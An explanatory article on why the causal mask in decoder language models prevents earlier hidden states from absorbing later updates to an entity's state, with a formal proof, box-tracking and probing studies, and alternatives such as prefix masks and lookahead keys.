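# Causal masking and the recomputation of revised entity state in language models

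## Decoders, entity state and the tools used to study them

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Most of today's large ones are decoders, which are transformer neural networks that read from left to right and predict the next small piece of text at each point. For every piece, the network computes vectors, lists of numbers that hold the results of its processing so far. The causal mask restricts the computation at each piece to that piece and the ones before it, so text that reports a change can't alter the vectors for earlier text. In a story, for example, the hero may be in the kitchen and, two pages later, in the garden. By the time the model reaches the garden sentence, it has already computed its vectors for the kitchen sentence, and they stay the same.

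A much shorter text is enough to study the problem:

> The peach is in Box 1. The apple is in Box 2. Move the peach to Box 3. Box 3 contains the

The right continuation is "peach". The question is this: when the peach moves, which of the model's vectors can reflect the move?

### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If every word, numeral and full stop in the peach example is one token, the text has 25 tokens. "Peach" is at positions 2 and 17, the "1" of Box 1 at position 6, the "3" that gives the peach its new box at position 20, and the last "the" at position 25. The prefix of a position is everything up to and including it, so the prefix of position 2 is "The peach".

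The model turns each token into a starting vector, then passes the vectors through a series of layers that each revise them. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A 40-layer model computes 40 hidden states for each of the 25 tokens in the peach example, or 1,000 in total. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model must therefore produce its answer at position 25, the query position.

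Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer on attention in *Attention Is All You Need*. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Only attention passes information from one token to another. Every other component works on one position at a time, as Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*. Whatever the hidden state at position 25 holds about the peach must therefore have come through attention.

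The mechanism is a weighted lookup. From the hidden state at each position, the layer computes three further vectors by multiplying with matrices that the model learned in training. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, gloss them roughly as follows. The query stands for what the current position is looking for, the key works as a label on a position that others may look up, and the value is the content that a lookup brings back. The layer compares the query at position *i* with the key at position *j*, turns the match into a weight, and adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

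$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_i^{\top}k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{t\le i}\exp\!\left(q_i^{\top}k_t/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and *o* is the output, which the layer then combines with the hidden state at position *i*. The weights for each position sum to 1. A layer runs several of these lookups, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

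### The causal mask and the key-value cache

The causal mask is the condition *j* ≤ *i* in the formula. In practice, the model computes the match for every pair of positions, then adds minus infinity wherever the key comes later than the query, which makes the weight exactly zero. The mask is needed because a model trained to predict the next token would learn nothing if it could see that token, and because later tokens do not exist yet when the model writes new text. The translation system of Vaswani and colleagues had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. Only the decoder had the mask, so each position in the encoder could attend to all the others. Decoder language models have no encoder and apply the mask to the whole text.

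In the peach example, position 17 can attend to position 2, but position 2 cannot attend to later positions such as 6 and 17. The hidden state at the first "peach" therefore has no access even to the box where the peach starts out, because the text mentions that box later. The earliest hidden state that can combine the peach with Box 1 is the one at the numeral.

The mask also reduces the computation needed to generate text. To produce a new token, the model needs the query of only the newest position, but the keys and values of every position so far. It stores the keys and values from earlier steps in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this works because the keys and values of past tokens never change. The cache is large. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Kwon and colleagues put it at 800 kilobytes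 per token, or about 20 megabytes for the peach example.

The cached entry for a token depends on all the tokens before it, so the same word at two places in a text has two different entries. The entry for "peach" at position 17 differs from the one at position 2 because it depends on sixteen earlier tokens, including both sentences about where the fruit is.

### Entities, updates and the box task

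An entity is a thing described in a text, such as the peach or Box 3, and a mention is a place where the text names it. Entity state is what is true of the entity at a given point in the text. An update is a statement that changes an entity's state, such as "Move the peach to Box 3." The revised state is the state after the update. Outdated state is anything that still carries the earlier value, whether the words "The peach is in Box 1" or the hidden states the model computed from them.

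If entity states were never updated, tracking them would be a recall problem. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measure how many assignments a model can hold before it loses track of which value belongs to which entity. They say explicitly that their experiments do not measure updates, so a model could do well on their test and still fail as soon as an entity's state changes.

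Most work on updates in text uses a test from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Kim and Schuster had reason to distrust earlier evidence from Li and colleagues (2021), who described beakers of coloured liquid to a model and then used a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states, to recover what each beaker held after a series of instructions. The probe was right for about 75% of the beakers, but Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of the cases were trivial, because either the beaker's contents had not changed or an instruction such as "drain" was enough to show that it was empty. On the remaining cases the probe was right 3.1% of the time.

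Kim and Schuster's test has seven boxes, each holding at most three objects from a list of 100 ordinary nouns such as "book" and "brain". A description gives the starting contents, followed by twelve random operations that each put a new object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The model has to complete the sentence "Box N contains", and its answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. Kim and Schuster ask about all seven boxes before the first operation and after each of the twelve, which makes 91 questions per scenario.

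The design prevents several shortcuts. Objects are placed at random, so general knowledge (eggs tend to end up in bowls) does not help. No operation empties a box outright, so no single phrase lets a model ignore what came before. When a model is given worked examples or extra training, the starting descriptions in the test follow a different pattern from those it saw. Kim and Schuster also report accuracy by the number of operations that touched the box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) explains that this is because a model can get the right answer for an untouched box by copying from the opening description.

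The peach example is a shortened version of this task. Its wording follows *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which puts the object before the box, whereas Kim and Schuster wrote "Box 1 contains the book". The example is short enough to follow token by token, but it is easier than the full task. A model could produce "peach" by copying the object from the one earlier sentence that names Box 3, without tracking that Box 1 is now empty. Conclusions about updating therefore require the longer versions.

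*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) calls the full task the most influential test of its kind, but objects that moving things among numbered boxes is fundamentally unlike the implicit updating readers do in ordinary narrative. The same study found that models do far better on more natural stories than the box results suggested. The artificiality is partly an advantage for studying mechanisms, because the experimenter knows exactly which token carries each piece of information.

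### Probing and patching

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. To build one for the peach, a researcher runs the model on thousands of box texts, records the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and labels each recording with the box that the peach is in. The researcher then fits a matrix *W* and a vector *b* so that *Wh + b* gives the highest score to the right box for as many hidden states *h* as possible, and tests the result on new texts. A per-mention probe uses only the hidden state at a single mention of the entity. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the researcher trains the probe separately, without involving the model's own predictions. The information may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover", meaning that earlier processing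 produced it but no later processing uses it.

Experiments show this gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing some hidden states changed the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens no longer affected the answer. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a hidden state plays no role. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), examining the probe's weights does not settle the question either, because the features that align best with a probe need not be the ones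 that drive the model's behaviour.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, by changing that state and observing the output. In the peach example, a researcher first runs the model on a second text, which has "pear" in both places where the original has "peach", and saves the hidden states. The researcher then runs the model on the peach text, but replaces the hidden state at one position and layer, such as position 20 at layer 15, with the saved one before the model computes the rest. If "pear" becomes more likely at position 25, the model's later computation depends on what that hidden state held about the fruit. If nothing changes, the answer probably reached position 25 by another route. Repeating this for every position and layer shows where the identity of the moved object matters.

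What a patching experiment shows depends on the direction of the swap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying hidden states from a working run into a failing one shows which are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from a failing run into a working one shows which are necessary to keep it. If either of two hidden states is enough to produce "peach", corrupting one has no effect, and an experimenter who tried only that would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If both are required, restoring one in a failing run does nothing, and an experimenter who tried only that would make the same mistake. Patching also traces only what differs between the two texts. The peach and pear texts name the same boxes, so swapping hidden states between them cannot locate where the model processes the box number.

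### Binding IDs

The best-known account of how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity comes from patching. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model marks the hidden states at "Alice" and "France" with one internal tag, called a binding ID, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" with another. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country that has Bob's binding ID.

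Two predictions of this account held up. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the hidden states at the first country with those from the same place in another text, the model paired Alice with the new country and still paired Bob with his original one. When they swapped the positions of the two countries, the answers hardly changed, so the tag doesn't just record the word's position. They then estimated the difference between the two tags as a vector and used it to switch the tags on the countries. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, as expected if the model now paired each person with the other's country. Switching the tags on the people as well restored accuracy to 0.97 and 0.99.

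*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, later found that lookup by order in the text works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a context but becomes unreliable in the middle. Models supplement it with a lexical mechanism, which uses the identity of the partner word, and a reflexive one, which uses a direct pointer to the answer. In all of these experiments, each entity keeps its original partner. In the peach example, the text links the peach first to Box 1 and then to Box 3, and a tag from the first sentence doesn't indicate which link is current.

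### Eager and lazy computation

A model could work out the revised state when it reads the update (eager computation) or when it has to answer a question (lazy computation). Under eager computation, some hidden state would already represent by the full stop at position 21 that the peach is in Box 3 and Box 1 is empty, whatever question comes next. Under lazy computation, the hidden states of the third sentence would record little more than the instruction, and the model would combine it with the earlier sentences only when it reaches "Box 3 contains the". Tang and colleagues test the same contrast, which they call incremental and non-incremental tracking.

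With an eager model, a probe could read the location of every object from the hidden states before any question arrives, whereas with a lazy model it would find only the contents of the queried box, and only near the query position. Eager computation has to keep all seven boxes up to date, including those never asked about, but any later question then takes a single lookup. Lazy computation skips those updates, so at the query position the model has to sort current facts from outdated ones across the whole text. The causal mask permits both, since in either case the model computes the peach's current location at position 20 or later.

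## Why an earlier mention cannot take in a later change

The hidden state at the first "peach" is the same whether or not the peach later moves. This follows from the structure of a decoder's layers alone, so it holds for models of any size and with any training.

### The proof

The tokens of a text are $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position *i* after layer $\ell$, with $h_i^{(0)}$ as the starting vector. We claim that only the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_i$ can affect $h_i^{(\ell)}$. If so, two texts that match up to and including position *i* have the same hidden state there at every layer, however they continue.

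The proof goes up the layers one at a time. In GPT-2, an early decoder, the starting vector is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position:

$$h_i^{(0)}=E(x_i)+P(i)$$

The prefix fixes both the token and its position, so the claim holds before the first layer.

Suppose the claim holds after layer $\ell-1$. Layer $\ell$ computes the query at position *i* from $h_i^{(\ell-1)}$, and the key and value at each position *j* from $h_j^{(\ell-1)}$. The attention output at *i* uses only the keys and values with *j* ≤ *i*. Each of these depends only on $x_1,\dots,x_j$, which are all in the prefix of *i*, so the attention output depends only on that prefix. The feed-forward part, the additions and the rescaling of each vector all work on position *i* alone. The claim therefore holds after layer $\ell$ and, by induction, after every layer.

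The mask acts before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. It adds minus infinity to the match scores of later tokens, which removes those tokens from both the numerator and the denominator of the attention formula. If the model instead set their weights to zero after scaling, later tokens would still affect the remaining weights.

Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves the same result under the name "causal prefix invariance" by adding a single token to the end of a text. The new token adds a row to the bottom of every matrix in the layer. The mask sets the old rows' attention weights on the new token to zero, so the old rows stay the same. Repeating the step covers a continuation of any length. Pakniyat also derives from this result that the key-value cache is exact, meaning that the cache and a new token together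 give the same next prediction as processing the whole text again.

*Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) extends the induction to any fixed mask, including masks that let some layers attend only to nearby tokens. A hidden state can then depend only on the positions it can reach through a chain of permitted steps. Training can't add to these positions, though it may lead a model to ignore some of them.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, changed one field in a prompt, such as the status of an order, and compared the caches from the original and changed prompts. The difference between their keys and values before the field was exactly 0.0.

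### The peach example, position by position

Deleting "Move the peach to Box 3." from the 25-token text leaves the first 14 tokens, up to the full stop after "Box 2", unchanged. In a 40-layer model, the 560 hidden states at those positions are therefore identical in both versions, including every hidden state at the first "peach" and at "Box 1".

Deleting the sentence also shifts the later words, which makes them harder to compare. Changing it to "Move the apple to Box 3" gives a cleaner contrast, because the peach stays where it is and the text stays the same length. The two texts then differ only in the token at position 17.

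| Positions | Tokens | Starting vectors | Hidden states in layers 1 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | "The peach is in Box 1" to "Move the" | same | same |
| 17 | "peach" or "apple" | different | can differ |
| 18–25 | "to Box 3. Box 3 contains the" | same | can differ |

The 640 hidden states in the first row cannot depend on which fruit moves, so the remaining 360 must account for the model answering "peach" to one text and "apple" to the other. At position 25, both texts have the word "the" with the same starting vector, but the hidden states there can differ as early as the first layer, where attention can bring in information from position 17. Activation patching between the two texts at positions 1 to 16 would change nothing, since it would replace each vector with an identical one.

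The hidden state at the first "peach" cannot include even the starting location, because the text gives the location only after that word. Word order determines which mention lacks information about the other. In Kim and Schuster's wording, "Box 1 contains the peach", the hidden state at "peach" can include the box, but the one at "Box 1" comes too early to include the contents.

The second "peach", at position 17, comes after the starting location, so its representation can encode that location. But it is in the middle of the update, three tokens before the number of the new box. The text never names the peach again, so no mention of the peach has the revised state in its prefix, although the mentions of Box 3 at positions 20 and 23 do.

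Ordinary prose produces the same effect. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studies sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where a reader first thinks the man hunted the deer and has to revise that at "ran". In a second version, "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", he did hunt the deer. The hidden states at "the deer" are identical in both versions because the words up to that point are the same.

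### What the proof assumes

The proof compares two runs with the same tokens at the same positions, the same mask, the same weights and, if the model uses any randomness, the same random values. Several familiar situations look like exceptions because one of these conditions fails. The proof does not cover some architectures that drop the mask or change the weights while processing the text.

Adding to a text can change its existing tokens even when their characters stay the same. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a text that ends in "pipe" and continues with "line". The tokenizer of Llama 3.1, a family of open models, has a single token for "pipeline", which replaces the old last token. In the peach example, adding "2" after "Box 1" may replace the token "1" with "12". Such changes usually stay close to the join. When Zhang and Cao replayed 56,052 additions to the transcripts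 of AI agents, re-tokenizing a small window around the join was enough in all but three cases, and a wider window worked for those. They also found that no fixed window is always safe, because rules about digits and spaces can carry a change further back.

Edited histories are more common. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* documentation, the coding agent Claude Code resends the whole conversation with each request, and the service reuses earlier work only for the opening stretch that exactly matches a previous request. Anthropic's *Context editing* guide says that clearing old tool results, the output of programs the agent has run, invalidates cached prefixes. The model also computes new hidden states when software replaces a long history with a summary. The same happens when a model reaches its length limit and drops its oldest tokens, because every remaining token then has a different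 prefix.

When the text is edited, the model discards the old hidden state and computes a new one rather than updating it. The new state can differ only if the edit comes at or before its position. If the first sentence of the example becomes "The peach is in Box 3," the hidden state at position 2 stays the same because its prefix is still "The peach". For the hidden state at "peach" to reflect the new location, the location has to come before the word, as in "Box 3 contains the peach."

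Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, tested how much this ordering matters on long texts. They had models attempt each problem five times, saved the written reasoning, and gave it back in a fresh run, either before or after the original text. Models scored higher with the reasoning first in 26 of 27 comparisons. One task asks for the nodes leading to a given node in a long list of graph connections. On this task, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview got 29.2% of the answers exactly right on its first attempt, 43.0% with the reasoning after the list, and 81.8% with the reasoning before it. Both conditions used the same reasoning, so the difference comes from its position. The model can use the reasoning while processing the list only if the reasoning comes first.

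Software can also change the cache directly, without changing the text. The model then uses vectors it did not compute from the current tokens, so the proof no longer applies to them. Such edits show how far the old value has already spread. In one of Li's prompts, a rule allowed the cancellation of an order only if its status was "pending". Li replaced the cached keys and values of the status with those for a new status and left the rest of the cache unchanged. The model's decision still followed the old status. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit moved the decision −0.028 of the way to the one from a clean run, where 1 would be a full switch. When Li also recomputed everything after the status, the decision switched fully. Editing the status alone did work on an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning before deciding, apparently because it reread the status.

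An edit makes the cached entries after it out of date, because the model computed them from a prefix that no longer exists. *KVEraser* (2026) calls these entries "contaminated" by the deleted text, while the entries before the deletion stay valid. Correcting the positions of the later entries is not enough. Many models encode position by rotating the keys, and *PatchKV* (2026) notes that software can compute the right rotation for a shifted token, but that this does not reconstruct the content the token would have had under the new history.

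Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, separated the two effects using 600 histories in which later records replaced earlier ones. In one history, the creator of Abe Sapien is first Mike Mignola, of Dark Horse Comics, and then Andrew Stanton, of Pixar. They hid the outdated records from attention and asked the models about the earlier situation. Also recomputing the later hidden states without those records, with every position fixed, lowered accuracy by a further 19.8 to 41.3 percentage points in three models. Shifting the existing states to close the gaps, without recomputing them, changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The later states had evidently taken in information from the outdated records, as the causal mask allows.

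Finally, the proof treats numbers as exact, while computers round them. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) explains that the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers affects the result, and that using a cache changes this order. Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, measured the effect on 200 fixed prefixes in a 14-billion-parameter model. Caches built token by token were never bit-identical to caches built in one pass. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the median relative difference between the two caches was 0.012, and 166 of the 200 continuations eventually diverged. With 32-bit numbers, the median difference fell to about 0.000004 and no continuation changed.

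In practice, rounding therefore makes the hidden states only approximately the same, but it carries no information about the move back to the first "peach". Lorup's caches were bit-identical whenever the same procedure ran twice, so the differences came from how the computer did the arithmetic. The differences also did not clearly favor either cache. In BF16, the model got 93 answers right with one and 95 with the other.

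### Forecasts and addresses

An early hidden state can contain a forecast of a later change, but not the change itself. In a text that begins "On the hot stove, the ice", the hidden state at "ice" could already represent that the ice will probably melt. That state would be the same if the next sentence had someone put the ice back in the freezer. A forecast can be right for most continuations of a prefix, but it does not depend on which one follows.

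Models do form representations of this kind. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process with three internal states, which the sequences reveal only indirectly. At each token, a linear readout of the model's vectors closely matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the three states given the sequence so far. A hidden state may therefore represent the probabilities of several possibilities, even where a reader might expect a single fact.

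*Future Lens* (2023) trained simple models to predict tokens several steps ahead in ordinary text from a single hidden state. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why such predictions can succeed. A model may compute something at one position specifically because it will be useful at later positions, which the study calls pre-caching. Alternatively, the features that help predict the next token may also help with later ones, which it calls breadcrumbs. For small models such as GPT-2, the evidence pointed mainly to breadcrumbs, though pre-caching became more important with scale.

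More recently, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on general text to predict the token *k* steps ahead. Their accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight steps it was not clearly better than guessing from word frequencies at any layer of the three models tested. The first "peach" comes 18 tokens before the number of its new box. A linear probe for exact tokens could miss a vaguer expectation, such as that something will be moved. But a random procedure chooses the operations in Kim and Schuster's scenarios, so even a perfect forecaster would have little basis for predicting them.

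An early hidden state can also serve as an address. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that a later hidden state could associate a new value with it. In terms of binding IDs, the hidden state at the first "peach" might carry a tag. At position 17, which refers to the same fruit, the model would retrieve the tag through attention, and at position 20 it would combine the tag with Box 3. At the query position, it would find the tag that goes with Box 3 and trace it back to the word "peach". The answer would then depend on the vector at position 2, even though that vector never changes and never contains the new box.

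This route is possible, but the proof does not show that any model uses it. The proof does show why a model may still use the hidden state at the first "peach" even if "Box 3" cannot be read from it. The key at position 2 is fixed, but its weight depends on the query at the later position, which an update can change, so the same stored vector can strongly affect one later token and barely affect another.

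### Later does not mean only at the question

The mask prevents the model from computing the new location before the update appears, but allows it to do so before a question is asked, so the computation can be eager or lazy. In the peach example, six positions have the complete move in their prefix, from the "3" at position 20 to the "the" at position 25, and the model could compute the new location at any of them.

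Reading from left to right can even favour the eager approach. Zou and Tang consider a processor that reads each item once and keeps a running state, $s_i=U(s_{i-1},c_i)$, where $c_i$ is the new item and *U* is the update rule. If the starting state comes first, the processor only has to store the current state, which takes 3 bits for an object in one of seven boxes. If the starting state comes last, the processor may have to store where the object would end up from each of the seven boxes. There are $7^7$, or 823,543, possible mappings, and telling them apart takes 20 bits. The gap grows exponentially with the number of bits in the state.

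This is a worst case, and box texts are easier because a sentence like "Move the peach to Box 3" has the same result wherever the peach was before. A transformer also keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it can go back to the original sentences and relies less on a compact running state. Zou and Tang do not present their processor as a literal model of real long-text tasks.

The number of layers separately limits eager computation. Attention in one layer reads the output of the layer below, so when each update depends on the result of the previous one, each takes at least one layer. A 40-layer model could therefore compute at most 40 such updates one at a time. The twelve operations in Kim and Schuster's scenarios are within this limit, and a model that combines several updates in one step could exceed it.

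Li's experiments show that models can work out the consequence of a rule while reading the prompt and store it at later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks. Li kept the order's status the same and changed one token of the rule to flip the correct decision. Transplanting the cached entries from after the status carried over the entire flipped decision, with scores between 0.998 and 1.009 on the same scale as before. Transplanting only the changed token of the rule carried over almost nothing. The eight most influential positions accounted for 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while eight random positions accounted for at most 0.035.

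When a prompt has one rule and one status, it is fairly obvious which conclusion will be needed. It is less obvious with seven boxes and a dozen operations, and Tang and colleagues found that models given such prompts process the changes to the queried box in parallel at the last token. They suspect that the wording contributes, because a model has less need to keep a running record when the operations name each object explicitly.

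## Models in which earlier positions can be updated

The proof that an early hidden state never changes depends on the causal mask. Without the mask, attention at position 2 could reach the words at positions 17 to 20, so the hidden state at the first "peach" could include information about the move. Several kinds of model drop or loosen the mask, while others keep it but let later text change something else, such as a token's key or a running memory.

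### An encoder that reads in both directions

The beaker study that Kim and Schuster criticised, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), used BART and T5. Both models pair an encoder with a decoder, and the encoder has no causal mask on the input. The first of the study's two datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text opens with the contents of every beaker in a fixed form, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and continues with instructions to drain, pour or mix. Li and colleagues trained the models to predict the next instruction. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to recover what each beaker held at the end of the text.

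The probe's input came only from the opening description. For the first beaker, it was the average of the eight hidden states at "the first beaker has 2 green" and the comma after it. The probe transformed this average with a learned matrix and compared the result with the model's encodings of candidate sentences, such as "the first beaker has 1 red". The closest match was its answer.

The probe was right for 75.0% of beakers in BART and 75.5% in T5. Assuming that every beaker kept its original contents was right for 62.7%, and the best probe on a network with random weights reached 64.9%. The probe was right for every beaker in 7.6% of texts in BART and 14.3% in T5, while the no-change assumption was not right for every beaker in any text.

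In BART, the probe's error rate was 13.3% for beakers whose contents stayed the same and 44.6% for those whose contents changed. It therefore recovered the new contents of 55.4% of the changed beakers from words that state the old contents. Kim and Schuster's objection still applies, since most of these successes were probably beakers that ended up empty, and a single instruction can show that a beaker is empty. But that instruction comes after the description, so the encoder must have carried the information back to the earlier words.

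A decoder could not do this, because a probe on its representation of the opening description would have to give the same answer whatever instructions followed. The probe could learn the most common outcome for each opening, which might make it slightly more accurate than assuming that nothing changes.

The second dataset, TextWorld, consists of transcripts of text-based games in which a player opens doors, picks up keys and so on. Here Li and colleagues compared probes on the first and last mentions of each entity:

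| | BART, first mention | BART, last mention | T5, first mention | T5, last mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts about an entity or pair correct | 93.6% | 96.5% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| All facts about the whole situation correct | 49.6% | 55.1% | 51.5% | 58.6% |

Reading an entity's facts from its last mention worked only slightly better than reading them from its first. A baseline that assumed no change got only 9.7% of whole situations right, so the first mention held information about later events. Mentions of other entities held this information too. Reading an entity's facts from mentions of a different entity lowered the per-entity score by just 2.4 points in BART and 1.4 in T5. In Alchemy the information was more local, and the description of the wrong beaker was barely more useful than guessing the most common final contents.

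Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They wrote pairs of Alchemy texts with the same opening description. The first text then described draining one beaker completely, and the second described draining another. They encoded both texts, then replaced part of the first encoding with hidden states from the second, only at the description of the beaker drained in the second text. No real text produces this mixture, but it should represent both beakers as empty. The decoder then generated the next instruction from it.

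The swap raised the share of instructions that were possible with both beakers empty from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART and from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5. It also lowered the share of BART's instructions that were consistent with the first beaker being empty, from 96.2% to 86.7%. Even so, the results show that the models use the original description to determine what a beaker holds now. In a decoder, the same swap would have no effect because both texts begin with the same words.

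### Two-way attention over the prompt

A decoder can gain some of this ability through a different mask. If the prompt has *c* tokens, a prefix mask lets position *i* attend to position *j* whenever

$$j\le i\quad\text{or}\quad (i\le c\ \text{and}\ j\le c).$$

Every prompt token can then attend to every other prompt token, while answer tokens still attend only to earlier tokens. If the prompt were the whole peach example, the hidden state at the first "peach" could represent Box 3. That state would become fixed once the model began to answer, so a further move in the answer could not change it.

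Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) tested this mask in *Masking in Multi-hop QA* on questions that require several documents. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born, when one document names the director and another gives that person's birthplace. If the birthplace document comes first, a decoder processes it before reading that this person directed the film.

Huang and colleagues trained eight decoders on 19,938 such questions, once with the causal mask and once with the prefix mask. The test had 2,417 questions, each with up to 20 documents, most of them irrelevant. They also put the relevant documents in the order of the reasoning (forward) or in reverse (backward). The last two columns give the forward score minus the backward score, in percentage points.

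| Model | Accuracy, causal mask | Accuracy, prefix mask | Order gap, causal mask | Order gap, prefix mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27.1% | 30.3% | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.1% | 44.8% | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2% | 52.2% | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 63.0% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.3% | 64.9% | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.1% | 40.9% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.6% | 59.6% | 3.7 | 1.5 |
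| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 65.5% | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The prefix mask raised accuracy in all eight models, by 3.3 points on average, and cut the average order gap from 4.3 points to 1.6. The drop in the order gap is more specific evidence than the gain in accuracy, some of which may come from the model processing each document in light of the question. The prefix mask allows this even though the prompts put the question after the documents.

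Order effects can have causes other than the causal mask. Flan-T5, a family of encoder-decoder models, processes its input in both directions, yet its 3-billion-parameter version scored 4.6 points higher on forward than on backward order. Two related encoder-decoder models, T0 and T0pp, did not show this forward advantage, which Huang and colleagues attribute to Flan-T5's training data.

The prefix mask also helped on a second dataset, without further training. On one part of it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.4% with the causal mask and 56.1% with the prefix mask. The original model, with no training on such questions, scored 59.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Written reasoning adds later positions, where a decoder can compute information that the earlier positions could not contain. But it was not a general substitute for the prefix mask, since the same model scored only 44.6% on the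 main test when it wrote out its reasoning.

A model trained with the causal mask needs more training to use two-way attention well. Tokens inside the two-way part of the input cannot serve as ordinary next-token training targets, because each position can attend to the token it would have to predict. Two-way attention also complicates caching. When a user adds a message to a conversation, the software can either include it in the two-way part and recompute every earlier hidden state, or leave it outside and keep the earlier states unchanged. Repeating the prompt is an alternative that keeps the causal mask.

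These questions are difficult because they require combining documents that are all true at the same time, and none of them involves an update. The results show that access to later text helps, but they do not show how well a decoder with a prefix mask would revise an entity's state.

### Lookahead keys

A smaller change leaves the hidden states fixed and updates only the keys, which determine how much attention a token receives. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, give each token two keys. The ordinary key stays fixed. The lookahead key starts at zero and changes each time a new token arrives. When token *t* comes in, the lookahead key of an earlier token *s* becomes

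$$u_s^{(t)}=u_s^{(t-1)}+\sigma\!\left(\frac{\tilde q_s^{\top}\tilde k_t}{\sqrt d}\right)\tilde v_t .$$

The vectors with tildes are an extra query, key and value that the layer computes for this purpose. The function σ gives a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the new token's content goes into the old token's key. Ordinary attention weights must sum to 1, which would force every token to absorb something from the text after it, whereas the σ values can all be close to zero.

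The current token *t* then scores each earlier token with both keys:

$$\text{score}_{ts}=\frac{q_t^{\top}k_s}{\sqrt d}-\mathrm{SiLU}\!\left(\frac{q_t^{\top}u_s^{(t)}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x).$$

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The SiLU term, which is subtracted from a token's score, has no upper limit but never falls below about −0.28. The lookahead key can therefore lower the score by any amount but raise it by at most about 0.28. Such an increase multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by only about 1.3, so the lookahead key mainly reduces the weight of earlier tokens.

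Lookahead keys would suit outdated states. In the peach example, the move could change the lookahead key of the "1" at position 6 so that later questions about the peach give that position less weight. Because the values are fixed, a later token that does attend to the position would still get the same information from it. The first "peach" would still contain nothing about Box 3. Song and colleagues suggest that updating the values too could help, but leave an efficient method to future work.

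The experiments used models of four sizes, from 160 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Lookahead keys lowered the loss on unseen text by 0.006 in the smallest model and by 0.025 to 0.036 in the other three. In the largest model, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell from 11.31 to 10.92. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points, depending on the size of the model and whether the prompt included worked examples. A version in which each key takes in only the next few hundred tokens did about as well.

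The fixed keys were still necessary. Removing them from a small model raised the loss from 2.920 to 3.021. Training was also easily disrupted. Without the SiLU function, the 1.3-billion-parameter model failed after about 1,500 steps.

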